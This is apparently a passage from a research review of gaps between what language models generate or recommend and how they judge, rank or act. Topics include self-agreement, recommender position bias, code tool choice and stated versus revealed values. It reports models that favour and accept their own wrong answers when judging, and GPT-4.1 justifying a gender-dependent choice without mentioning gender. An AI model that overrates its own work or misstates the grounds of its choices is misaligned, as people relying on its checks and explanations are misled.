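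The paper describes the loss of accuracy as mild, which is fair for categories but not for every task. With Gemma on trivia questions, the correlation rose from 19 to 57, but the generator's mean reciprocal rank fell from 53 to 10. This measure averages 1/rank for the correct answers and multiplies it by 100, so a model that ranked every correct answer tenth would score 10. The validator also got worse, accepting 40% of the correct answers, down from 64%. The two Llama models lost little generator accuracy on the same task. Training on "Yes" and "No" can damage generation because the model uses the same weights to generate answers and to judge them.

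### Why a gap can be reasonable

RankAlign's target is open to question. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same event, but a model that writes ordinary English should generate the first far more often. A validator that followed the generator's order would have to score the medical term lower, although it is just as correct.

In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how a consistent model should score answers. Suppose a model is 90% sure that helium is a noble gas and equally sure about oganesson. When it takes both to be correct, it answers "helium" 40% of the time and "oganesson" 1% of the time, because helium comes up more in ordinary writing. Its overall probabilities are then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for helium and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for oganesson, so it is 40 times as likely to answer "helium" even though it is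 equally confident in both answers.

Asking for an incorrect answer reveals how much of that ratio comes from frequency. The model would then name a gas only if it took it to be wrong, giving 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for helium and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for oganesson. Dividing the first pair of probabilities by the second gives 9 for both gases, which is exactly the odds of a 90% belief. In general,

odds that the answer is correct = P(answer when asked for a correct one) / P(answer when asked for an incorrect one) × r

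where r compares how readily the model says the word under the two requests. It is 1 in this example. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that it is close to 1 in real models, and acknowledge that they can't check. The frequency that cancels out here has the same role as the recall weights in the three-film example, where the model named film B most often although it chose film A over B.

The correction reduces the gap without any training. It raised the correlation between generator and validator from 0.32 to 0.48 when Gemma 2 9B gave examples of categories. A version that needs less compute, which divides by the probability of the answer with no prompt, raised it to 0.50. This second version lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22 for Gemma 4 31B on coding problems, although the paper says that both versions help on every task.

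Rodriguez and colleagues then built the correction into training and compared the result with the older methods on newer models. When Gemma 2 9B followed instructions with strict requirements, such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders, their method raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.63. RankAlign lowered it to 0.30 and consistency fine-tuning to 0.01. These figures describe how well a model scores a fixed set of answers. Rodriguez and colleagues do not show that the model's best answer improves.

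Besides frequency, another reason for a gap is that recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and tested them throughout. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts declined faster than their ability to confirm them. When the researchers replaced the answer to a question, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both the old and the new as correct.

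The same difference appears in current commercial models. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When judging scores it was given, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. More reasoning did not close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

These figures show why a low rate of self-agreement can be a good sign. The experiment used scores supplied by the researchers, but suppose that GPT-5.4 judged its own answers in the same way. It would accept 80% of the half that were right and 12% of the half that were wrong, so it would endorse only 46% of its answers overall. The rate would be this low mostly because the model checks answers better than it recalls them.

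### Do better judges also write better answers?

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) studies generation–evaluation consistency, the correlation between a group of models' ranking as writers and their ranking as judges. The term sounds like generator–validator consistency, but it describes a group of models rather than a single model. The study ranked 15 models as writers by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to those of an older GPT-4, and as judges by how closely their verdicts on pairs of answers matched GPT-4o's.

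The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult and often technical requests, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, whose requests are more open-ended. Both figures exclude the pairs on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which made up over half of the data. Including those pairs lowers the correlations to 0.79 and 0.74. Using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard for both rankings may also raise the correlation, since a model with similar preferences has an advantage in both.

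A high correlation of this kind says nothing about whether any one model agrees with itself. In the invented example below, three models each answer ten questions and then judge their own answers:

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Right answers it rejects | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answers it rejects | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct verdicts | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Own answers it rejects | 4 | 4 | 4 |

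X is the best at both tasks and Z the worst, so the rank correlation between answering and judging is 1. Yet every model rejects four of its own ten answers. A developer can use the correlation to help choose between models, but not to find out whether the chosen model's verdicts predict its answers.

Liu and colleagues used their finding to build AlignEval, a benchmark that ranks models only on how well they judge answers. The rankings from its GPT-4o version had a correlation of 0.86 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. Averaging AlignEval's ranks with those from IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, raised the correlation to 0.95, although IFEval alone reached 0.92. Liu and colleagues also warn that training a model to be a better judge could raise its rank without improving its answers.

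### Models that favour their own answers

If a judge favours its own writing, a test of self-agreement will overstate how well its answers and judgments match. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. In *UDA* (2025), a study of how to correct this bias, some models overrated their own Arena-Hard answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

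A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this preference is not necessarily a bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) makes this point about judges that favour models from their own family, and cites work that uses tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from quality. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each had the most trouble spotting errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's trouble with its own solutions must therefore be partly due to how hard those errors were to see, rather than to favouritism alone.

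*Verification Mirage* (2026) controls for this better. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged a fixed set of wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written each one. Because every answer was wrong, no model had a good reason to prefer its own. The analysis also adjusted for judges that accept too many answers in general and for errors that all judges tend to accept. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own.

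If the same held for GPT-5.4 and basketball scores, its chance of accepting a wrong score would rise from 12% to between 24% and 54% when the score was its own. It would then look more consistent, endorsing between 52% and 67% of its answers instead of 46%, because it was missing more of its mistakes.

None of this requires a model to recognise its own writing, since a model that misreads a scan when answering may misread it again when checking. Recognition might still contribute in other settings. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models that were better at identifying their own text also favoured it more, though this correlation does not show that recognition caused the preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which studies open-ended tasks, instead examines response style and the data used in the later stages of training.

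### Matters of taste

When a model's answer conflicts with its verdict, researchers can check which to trust for arithmetic or basketball scores, but not for humour or films. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the rewrites, but this only adds a third opinion. Human ratings would show which answer people agree with, but a model can have a stable preference that most people don't share.

The humour task comes closest to a test of taste, though an easy one. GPT-4 chose its own rewrite over the original 94% of the time across the styles tested, but the original was a plain sentence that nobody had tried to make funny. Recommending something means choosing it over other good options, so a harder test would compare the rewrite with another model's attempt or with a second attempt by the same model. The experiment with city names did compare outputs from a single model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote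 the list that models then judged, but Gemini was not asked to name a favourite first.

Davidson and colleagues class taste as a separate kind of gap between checking and producing. People can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and models can prefer a stronger model's text to their own. This gap is a good explanation for a model that writes a weak joke and then prefers someone else's. Differences in recall are a better explanation for a model that recommends one film and then chooses another, because naming a film takes no creative skill.

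The correction by Rodriguez and colleagues assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, but it suggests a way to measure the effect of a title's frequency. A researcher could ask a model many times for a film worth seeing and many times for a film to avoid. Titles that are merely famous should turn up under both requests, while titles the model favours should turn up mostly under the first. If the ratio of a title's appearances under the two requests matched the model's choices between pairs of films, frequency would explain much of the gap between recommending and choosing.

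## Experiments on recommenders that rank supplied items or generate their own

A recommender system suggests items to a particular user, usually based on what that user has watched, bought or clicked. Developers use language models in these systems in two ways. In a ranking (or discriminative) design, another system picks a small set of candidates and the model ranks them. In a generative design, the model writes its own recommendations, either as titles or as codes that stand for items in a catalogue. Developers usually use both designs to predict what the user will want next, not to measure what the model prefers.

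### One viewing history in both designs

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, tested the ranking design with GPT-3.5, without training it on any user data. One of their sample prompts lists the films a user has watched, beginning with *Multiplicity* and *Jurassic Park*, and identifies *Dead Presidents* as the most recent. The model must then rank 20 candidates, such as *Sister Act* and *Sunset Blvd.*, by how likely the user is to want to watch each one next. GPT-3.5 wrote its ranking as text, and a program matched the titles to the candidates. In about 3% of cases, the model named something that wasn't on the candidate list.

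A generative recommender would get the same history but no candidates. It might write a title, or it might use semantic IDs, which are short sequences of tokens that similar items partly share. *Jurassic Park* could have the code 12-6 and its sequel, *The Lost World*, 12-7. The user's history becomes a string of codes, and the model generates the next code one token at a time. As *Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation* (2026) explains, the model's score for an item is usually the probability of generating its whole code:

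P(item) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × ...

with every probability also depending on the user's history.

Researchers can check these predictions by hiding the last item a user chose. Hou and colleagues mixed the hidden film with 19 random ones, and GPT-3.5 ranked it first for 18% of users, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Ranking the films by popularity alone put it first for 23% of users, and a conventional recommender trained on the same dataset did so for 61%.

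The same experiment shows how to tell whether a model is predicting a user's taste or expressing its own. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell when Hou and colleagues replaced the user's viewing history with random films, so its rankings depended on the user and not only on its own preferences. Shuffling the real history made little difference, which suggests that the model made little use of how recently the user had watched each film. A model that predicts users' tastes well can rank *Cars 2* first for a child who loves animated cars, whatever the model's own preference.

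### The effect of popularity and order on rankings

GPT-3.5 tended to rank popular items higher. Hou and colleagues call this popularity bias and suggest that it arises because people write more about popular items, which makes those items more common in training text. But popularity also helps predict what someone will watch next. Ranking films by popularity alone beat GPT-3.5, so its mistakes on films can't all come from favouring popular titles too much.

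The order of the candidates in the prompt gives no such evidence, but it still affected the results. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped sharply when Hou and colleagues placed the hidden item among the last few candidates.

Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, measured the effect on the whole ranking by reversing the list. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to rank films or books for a user, then sent the same candidates in the opposite order. They also tried asking for one recommendation at a time, removing each chosen item before asking again. The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings from the original and reversed lists:

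| Items in the list | Films, ranked at once | Films, one at a time | Books, ranked at once | Books, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

A tau of 0.47 means that about 74% of pairs stayed in the same order. Sampling noise accounts for some of the disagreement, but probably not much. When Bito and colleagues didn't shuffle lists of ten films between runs, the rankings had an average tau of 0.90. Reversing those lists lowered it to 0.63. Tau stayed between 0.63 and 0.67 whether the ten films were popular or obscure.

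Asking for one item at a time made the rankings more stable but not always more accurate. With lists of 30, the share of a user's three favourite candidates that reached the top five rose from 43% to 50% for films but fell from 53% to 44% for books.

### Twenty orders of the same candidates

In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) removed sampling noise. Instead of having a model write a ranking, they sorted the candidates by the probability it gave to each one's label, so the same prompt always produced the same ranking. They did this for 20 random orders of each set of 25 candidates, with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

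They then treated the 20 rankings as observations of one system of preferences. For each pair, they counted how often A ranked above B, then searched for the single ranking that contradicted the fewest of these comparisons. Suppose A ranks above B in 80% of the rankings, B above C in 70%, and A above C in 90%. The ranking A, B, C then contradicts 20%, 30% and 10% of the comparisons for these pairs, or 20% on average. In the experiment, the best single ranking contradicted 10% to 14% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. For 20 random rankings, the figure would be over 40%. The models therefore had a recognisable order of preference, although their rankings also varied with the order of the prompt.

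The study also compared three remedies. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on films:

| Method | A relevant film in the top five | Verdicts contradicted | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 55.6% | 11% | 0.64 |
| Three shuffled rankings combined | 54.8% | 8% | 0.75 |
| One pick at a time, with reshuffling | 56.3% | 6% | 0.83 |
| Statistical correction for position | 59.2% | 36% | 0.12 |

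The statistical correction was the best method for getting a relevant film into the top five but by far the least consistent, and this was also true for the other models and for books. It first measures how a model's top pick depends on the relevant item's position. It then shuffles the candidates several times and uses the position of each top pick to estimate which item is relevant. This can identify a likely favourite, but much of the order below it probably depends on the random positions. A tau of 0.12 is therefore weak evidence about the model's own preferences.

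The correction also gave items from each input position a more equal chance of reaching the top five. Bito and colleagues rightly treat this as insufficient, because choosing five items at random would do the same. Without any correction, Llama 3.2 3B favoured items late in the list, while GPT-3.5 had done worse when the hidden item came late. A correction that assumes one direction of bias could therefore worsen another model's results.

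Labels can also affect a ranking. A model may favour the label "A" whatever it refers to, and if the first candidate is always labelled A, this preference can't be told apart from a preference for first place. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026), a study of ranking job candidates from their résumés, distinguishes this token bias from position bias and proposes a test for each. One way to separate the two effects is to change the label of the third résumé from C to A without moving it, then move the résumé and keep its label.

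Du and Liu also cite evidence that the label a model finds most probable in a multiple-choice question often differs from the answer it then writes, and that written answers change less when the options are reordered. Bito and colleagues derived their 2026 rankings from label probabilities, so the same models might give more stable rankings if they wrote them out. Recruiters can't easily avoid labels, because a model can't repeat a whole résumé each time it recommends someone.

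### How generation can lose the likeliest item

At temperature 0, a model can miss its most likely title when less likely titles share a first word, because their probabilities add up on that word, as when it chose *The Godfather* over *Casablanca*. Generative recommenders usually reduce this risk with beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step instead of one, but a beam that is too narrow can still miss the most likely title.

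Suppose a model has read the history with *Multiplicity*, *Jurassic Park* and *Dead Presidents*, and gives these invented probabilities to the next film:

| Film | Code | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lost World* | 12-7 | 14% |
| *Jumanji* | 12-3 | 13% |
| *Congo* | 12-9 | 11% |
| *Heat* | 47-2 | 12% |
| *Casino* | 47-5 | 11% |
| *Menace II Society* | 47-8 | 10% |
| *Groundhog Day* | 80-4 | 20% |

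The total probabilities of the first tokens 12, 47 and 80 are 38%, 33% and 20%, and films with other first tokens share the remaining 9%. A beam of two keeps only 12 and 47, so *Groundhog Day*, whose code starts with 80, drops out before the model compares any complete codes, and *The Lost World* comes first. Yet if the same probabilities governed a choice between those two films, the model would pick *Groundhog Day* 59% of the time. A beam of three would recover *Groundhog Day* because it would also keep 80.

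*Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) tracks this kind of loss in real recommenders, including cases where a separate model ranked the lost item highly for the same user. Niche items are especially likely to be lost. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026) argues that if their codes begin with unlikely tokens, much of the catalogue can become effectively unreachable, and that a larger model alone won't fix this.

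Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Generation to Item Ranking*, compared beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial outputs at each step, with scoring every item. They trained LC-Rec, a generative recommender, on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, then calculated its probability for each of the 9,922 items. With a beam of 50, its top ten shared 90.3% of their items with the top ten from the full ranking, and a beam of 100 raised the overlap to 94.8%. Scoring every item predicted users' next choices about 5% better than the beam of 50, on a measure that gives more credit the higher the right item appears, but it took 5 seconds per user instead of 0.7.

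The model, users, catalogue and probabilities were the same, so the search alone caused the disagreement. But the full ranking was also based on the probabilities of generating each item's code. Nobody showed LC-Rec a set of items and asked it to choose, so the experiment doesn't show whether its choices would match its recommendations.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that generating one token at a time need not distort the ranking, since multiplying each item's token probabilities recovers it exactly. Some recommenders save time by predicting all the tokens separately, which can lose the ranking. Suppose four items have the codes 1-1, 1-2, 2-1 and 2-2. If their probabilities are 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, each token has a 50% chance in each position. The same is true if the probabilities are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, which reverses the ranking. A decoder given only the separate token probabilities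 therefore can't distinguish the two cases. When Zhao and colleagues tried this kind of decoding, the results overlapped with LC-Rec's full ranking by 86.3%.

Their own system, DiGR, keeps the codes but generates no tokens. It averages the learned representations of an item's code tokens and compares the result with a representation of the user's history, scoring the whole catalogue in 0.07 seconds. Although DiGR was trained separately, its top ten overlapped 91.2% with LC-Rec's full ranking, slightly more than LC-Rec's own search with a beam of 50 did. *Gryphon* (2026) combines the two designs by generating codes and then reordering the items with a separate score for each.

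*Decoding Matters* (2024) finds that adjusting for title length can favor titles with "ghost tokens". These are tokens that are almost certain given the ones before them, such as "Rings" after "The Lord of the". Suppose a two-token title has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and a four-token title has 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.16. Averaging the log-probabilities gives the equivalent of 0.45 per token for the short title and 0.63 for the long one, so the less likely title ranks higher. The paper also finds that models copy features of items in the user's history, which makes the recommendations repetitive.

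Small biases in each token can also compound. If a model overrates each of three tokens in a popular item's code by a factor of 1.5, it overrates the item by a factor of about 3.4. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) reports that popularity bias grows at each generation step, with an average amplification of 246% for the most popular group of tokens. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026), popular items filled more than 97% of the recommendation lists. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) points to causes other than generation: pretraining text, records of user behaviour, and fine-tuning that fits popular items too closely.

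### One model that both lists and scores categories

In *SPECTRA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2027) used the same fine-tuned model, Qwen3-8B, both to generate and to judge. The model predicted from a user's history how their later activity would divide among 19 film genres on MovieLens or 26 types of business on Yelp. In the generative version, it wrote a ranked list of categories. In the discriminative version, it answered a yes/no question about each category. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the raw score for "No" from the raw score for "Yes" and used softmax to turn the differences into shares.

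The shares from SPECTRA were closer than the generated lists to users' later behaviour, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence 38% lower on MovieLens and 44% lower on Yelp. Part of this advantage would exist even if the lists ordered their categories correctly, because a short list assigns a zero share to every category it omits. A measure of ranking quality, which is more informative about order, was 41% higher for SPECTRA on MovieLens.

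Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the lists to a pull towards frequent categories. They model the chance of generating a category as proportional to

exp(preference score) × frequency^λ

where λ sets how strongly frequency matters. With λ at 1, frequency has the same role as the recall weights in the three-film example. Suppose a user's history makes the model favour film noir over drama by 2 to 1, but "drama" is 50 times as common in the training text. The model would then be 25 times as likely to write "drama". Its chance of writing "film noir" would be at most 4% at each step, and at most 20% over a list of five. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate λ, so the formula shows how a list could miss a favourite, not how often it does.

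The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On MovieLens, the top genre varied less between users in the generated lists than in SPECTRA's rankings. But the generated lists still gave about 22% of the total to the rarest third of genres, which made up 9.7% of what people watched. SPECTRA gave those genres 24%, and it underestimated drama, action and comedy.

On Yelp, the ranking-quality score for first place alone was 0.008 for the generated lists and 0.980 for SPECTRA. The format of the generated lists may have caused their low score. Frequency bias is an unlikely cause, since food and restaurants make up 64% of the Yelp data and a model biased toward frequent categories should have named them first.

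Judgments from one model also depend on how researchers extract them. On a short-video platform, Zhang and colleagues compared SPECTRA, a method for extracting predictions from a fine-tuned model, with three other methods applied to the same model, such as scoring the probability of each complete answer. SPECTRA scored a category the user went on to view above one the user didn't 94% of the time, compared with 78% to 84% for the other methods. However, none of the methods required the model to generate a recommendation freely.

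Comparing each output with later behaviour does not show how often the list and the scores agree. If each identified the true favourite category of 70% of users, they could agree for anywhere from 40% to 100% of users. A direct test would have the model rank the items from its own list alongside others from the catalogue.

### When models also judge the ranking

Developers can have an LLM judge grade a ranking instead of asking people. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this on web search, where a system ranks passages by how well they answer a query. They compared rankings by language models with one that sorted the same passages by human relevance labels, and with a deliberately damaged version in which the best and worst passages traded places. These are the scores for 43 queries, where 1 is the maximum:

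| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.864 |
| Same, best and worst swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| By Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| By RankT5, a trained ranking model | 0.731 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| By keyword matching | 0.506 | 0.689 | 0.712 |

Both judges scored the human-sorted ranking lower after it was damaged, but they scored the two model rankings above even the undamaged version. Balog and colleagues describe this as a bias towards rankers based on language models. Some reversal is expected whenever models and people disagree about relevance, because each ranking does best under the standard that produced it. Balog and colleagues treat the human labels as correct, which is reasonable for a search engine that serves people.

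Bias towards its own output explains little of Gemini 1.5 Flash's scoring. It scored its own ranking 0.961, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the same ranking 0.947. Both also gave RankT5 high scores. A bias towards machine-written text can't explain the result either, because all the rankings drew on the same passages. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the passages, the judge's scores for the human-sorted ranking did not change significantly.

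When a model ranks films for a user and then approves its own ranking, it applies the same standard twice, so its approval is not an independent check. Hou and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's rankings with the film each user watched next and found that they were less accurate than a simple popularity ranking.

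## Comparisons of what models recommend with what they do

A model can recommend one tool but use another when it does the job itself. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) compared what models recommended with what they used, for both programming languages and libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that programmers import.

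Twist and colleagues tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024 on ten software projects. Five projects, including a database and a web scraper (a program that collects data from websites), specified Python and left the choice of library open. The other five, including a low-latency trading platform, left the language open, and the researchers chose them because Python suits them poorly. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times at its default sampling settings. In separate prompts, it also ranked the best languages or libraries for the same project three times. The researchers averaged these three rankings into one and compared it with a ranking of the tools by how often the model had used them.

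With eight models and five projects, there were 40 chances for a model's top recommended language to be the one it used most. This happened in only seven. On the trading platform, it didn't happen with any model:

| Model | Top recommendation | Rank given to Python | Language used most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | C++ | 5th | Python, 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | C++ | 3rd | Python, 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | C++ | below 5th | Java, 63% |
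| Claude 3.5 Haiku | C++ | 5th | Python, 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rust | 5th | Python, 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | C++ | 5th | Python, 100% |
| DeepSeek LLM | C++ | 3rd | Python, 100% |
| Mistral 7B | C++ | 3rd | Python, 53% |

Random sampling doesn't explain this. When Twist and colleagues repeated the language projects with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, it still wrote the trading platform in Python every time.

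They also calculated Kendall's tau between the recommended and used rankings. For libraries, 9 of the 40 correlations were statistically significant, ranging from 0.41 to 0.73, and five of those came from the web scraper. For languages, none were significant.

These correlations make the disagreement over libraries look worse than it was. All eight models ranked the same library, SQLAlchemy, first for the database project and used it in at least 99% of samples, yet none of the eight correlations for that project was significant. The reason is that a model which always uses one tool leaves all the others tied for last place. The version of tau in the study allows for ties:

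tau = (pairs in the same order - pairs in reverse order) / √(pairs not tied in one ranking × pairs not tied in the other)

Suppose a model recommends five libraries in order and only ever uses its first choice. Both rankings put four of the ten pairs in the same order, and the other six pairs are tied in usage, so tau is 4/√(10 × 4) = 0.63. This is the highest score possible here, but a model that picked one of the five libraries at random would get it 20% of the time, so it can't be statistically significant. The number of matching first choices is more informative, and for languages it still shows a large mismatch.

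Both requests in this study were generative, so a model's written recommendation can be a poor guide to its other output even without a discriminative task.

### Habit, task demands or judgement

The simplest explanation for the Python code is that the models use Python out of habit. On six sets of programming exercises that didn't specify a language, they used Python for 90% to 97% of tasks. The label at the start of a code block also names the language, so a model often chooses Python before it writes any code.

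If the cause is habit, prompting a model to think about the programming language first should bring its code closer to its recommendations. Twist and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 Coder by adding an instruction to the coding prompt to think step by step about the language, double-check the reasoning for the choice, or rank the best languages before starting. The most-used language matched the top recommendation in 23 of 30 cases with these instructions, up from 3 of 10 without them. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini never used C++ for the trading platform. It used C++ in 88% of samples when told to think step by step, 66% when told to double-check, and 100% when told to rank the languages first.

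This is good evidence for habit, but the added instructions did more than give the model time to think. They mentioned the choice of language, which the original prompt had not, and one instructed the model to take its own list into account when choosing.

The task could also justify some of the models' use of Python. A programmer might sensibly write a quick first version in Python and build the final platform in C++, and a model may make fewer mistakes in Python. Twist and colleagues did not compare the quality of the programs, so they can't rule this out. But if the models had chosen Python for these reasons, we would expect more of them to keep it after thinking about the choice.

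A difference in judgement more plausibly explains one of the remaining mismatches. Qwen2.5 Coder ranked C# first and Dart sixth for an application with a graphical interface, but used Dart in 81% to 90% of samples under each of the three instructions. Thinking about the language did not remove its preference for Dart.

All eight models are now old. Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that coding agents, which work inside existing projects, use a wider range of libraries.

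### Values in short choices and long arguments

Writing a program differs from writing a list in many ways besides length. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) kept the subject more consistent by asking models about the same moral dilemmas in a short format and a long one. They tested five families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after it was trained to follow instructions or human preferences.

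The short answers came from 1,360 everyday dilemmas, to which the model replied only "Action 1" or "Action 2". In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure to values such as honesty and courage, and silence to privacy and independence. Nair and Wang used the choices to score 301 values with TrueSkill, a rating method designed for team video games. Each action's values form a team, and every value starts with a rating of 25. When the model chooses an action, the ratings of that action's values rise and those of the other action's values fall.

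This method has a weakness as a measure of values because it adds up the ratings within each team. In an example from the paper, a model first chooses an action with five values, including honesty and compassion, over one with two. The teams start at 125 and 50, so the result is expected and honesty rises only from 25 to 25.013. The model then chooses an action with honesty, courage and integrity over one with four values, including compassion. Because the smaller team won, honesty jumps to 29.465 and compassion falls to 20.561. A value's score therefore depends partly on how many labels the dataset gives each action, which has nothing to do with the model's preferences.

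For the long answers, each model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma. It had to begin with arguments for the action it agreed with and order them by its own value preferences. GPT-4o then separated the arguments and labelled each with values from the same list of 301. A value scored higher the earlier it first appeared, on average, in the answers that mentioned it.

Scores from short answers correlated only weakly with scores from long answers, whether the long answers contained 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The models' additional training improved this correlation modestly. Scores from long answers of different lengths also agreed only weakly, although scores from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than with scores from answers with 5. Agreement between lengths was generally even lower on 63 survey questions about topics such as crime and automation.

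Noise probably explains some of this. Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers at temperature 0.9 and compared the resulting scores. OLMo 7B's scores agreed poorly with each other, so they could not have agreed well with any other measure. For most of the other models, the scores correlated significantly between samples.

The length of an answer can also change the scores, even when the model puts the same arguments first. Suppose a model always mentions privacy in its third argument out of ten, and mentions honesty first in half of its answers and eighth in the rest. The average position is 0.3 for privacy and (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45 for honesty, so privacy ranks higher. If each answer stops after five arguments, privacy is still third, but its position is now 0.6. Honesty appears only in the answers that put it first, so its average position is 0.2. Honesty now ranks higher, although the remaining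 arguments are in the same order.

The comparison also depends on small models following an unusual instruction about how to order their arguments. If they instead put the most familiar argument first, the long answers would measure something closer to recall.

Nair and Wang also found that, in their long answers, the models tended to write more specific arguments for values they favoured less in short choices. In some cases this was because they added counterarguments, as Qwen2 7B did when it discussed avoiding conflict, which it favoured less than respect or trust. The detail in an argument is therefore a poor sign of how much weight the model gives the value when it chooses.

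### General principles and described situations

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applied this distinction to language models. It treated a model's answer to a question about a general principle as its stated preference, and its choice in a described situation as its revealed preference.

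In one example, GPT-4.1 answered yes when asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It was then given a scenario in which an autonomous car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one other person. GPT-4.1 chose to swerve, but it chose not to when swerving meant hitting two people instead of one.

Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a departure from the principle GPT-4.1 had endorsed, but that is debatable. Someone can accept one death to prevent five and still refuse to cause two, and an action can be morally acceptable without being what the car should do. The answers conflict only if the "yes" committed GPT-4.1 to saving as many lives as possible, and it wasn't asked about that.

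Another of their examples is more convincing because it compares two described situations. GPT-4.1 chose a partner for Peter and then for Kate, who are both attractive and earn $80,000. For Peter, it picked a very attractive woman earning $70,000 over an average-looking woman earning $90,000. For Kate, it picked the average-looking man with the higher income. Only the genders and names differed between the two cases. When asked to justify its choice for Kate, GPT-4.1 cited compatibility and financial stability and did not mention gender.

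The full test had 23 general questions, each with several described situations. Gu and colleagues paraphrased every general question ten times to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, then compared this with how often its choices followed the principle. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it 50%, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

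Gu and colleagues also used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.70 and Gemini 0.42, and they conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. But they calculated both measures from the same answers, so neither gives separate evidence about internal reasoning. The divergence grows faster when the stated preference is close to certain. A drop from 90% to 50% gives 0.51, while a drop of the same size from 70% to 30% gives 0.34.

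*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared how ten models ranked ten values in an abstract questionnaire and in concrete conflicts that forced a choice. Across models, abstract values concerned with the wider system generally ranked lower in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, while personal agency, established practices and the welfare of people close at hand ranked higher. Random noise is unlikely to shift many models in the same direction, but the change of format might, because a questionnaire can let a model rate every value highly, while a forced choice makes it favor one over another.

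### Letting models answer "equal" or "depends"

Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their comparison because it gave neutral answers to an average of 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts asked for one of two options. A test that accepts only "A" or "B" cannot properly score neutral answers. The model did choose an option when the prompt described a situation.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the effect of allowing neutral answers. To get the stated ranking, they asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time. The revealed ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model imagined itself as, for example, an AI system monitoring a clinical trial and chose between two actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. In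 the neutral versions, the model could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depended on the situation. All models ran at temperature 0.

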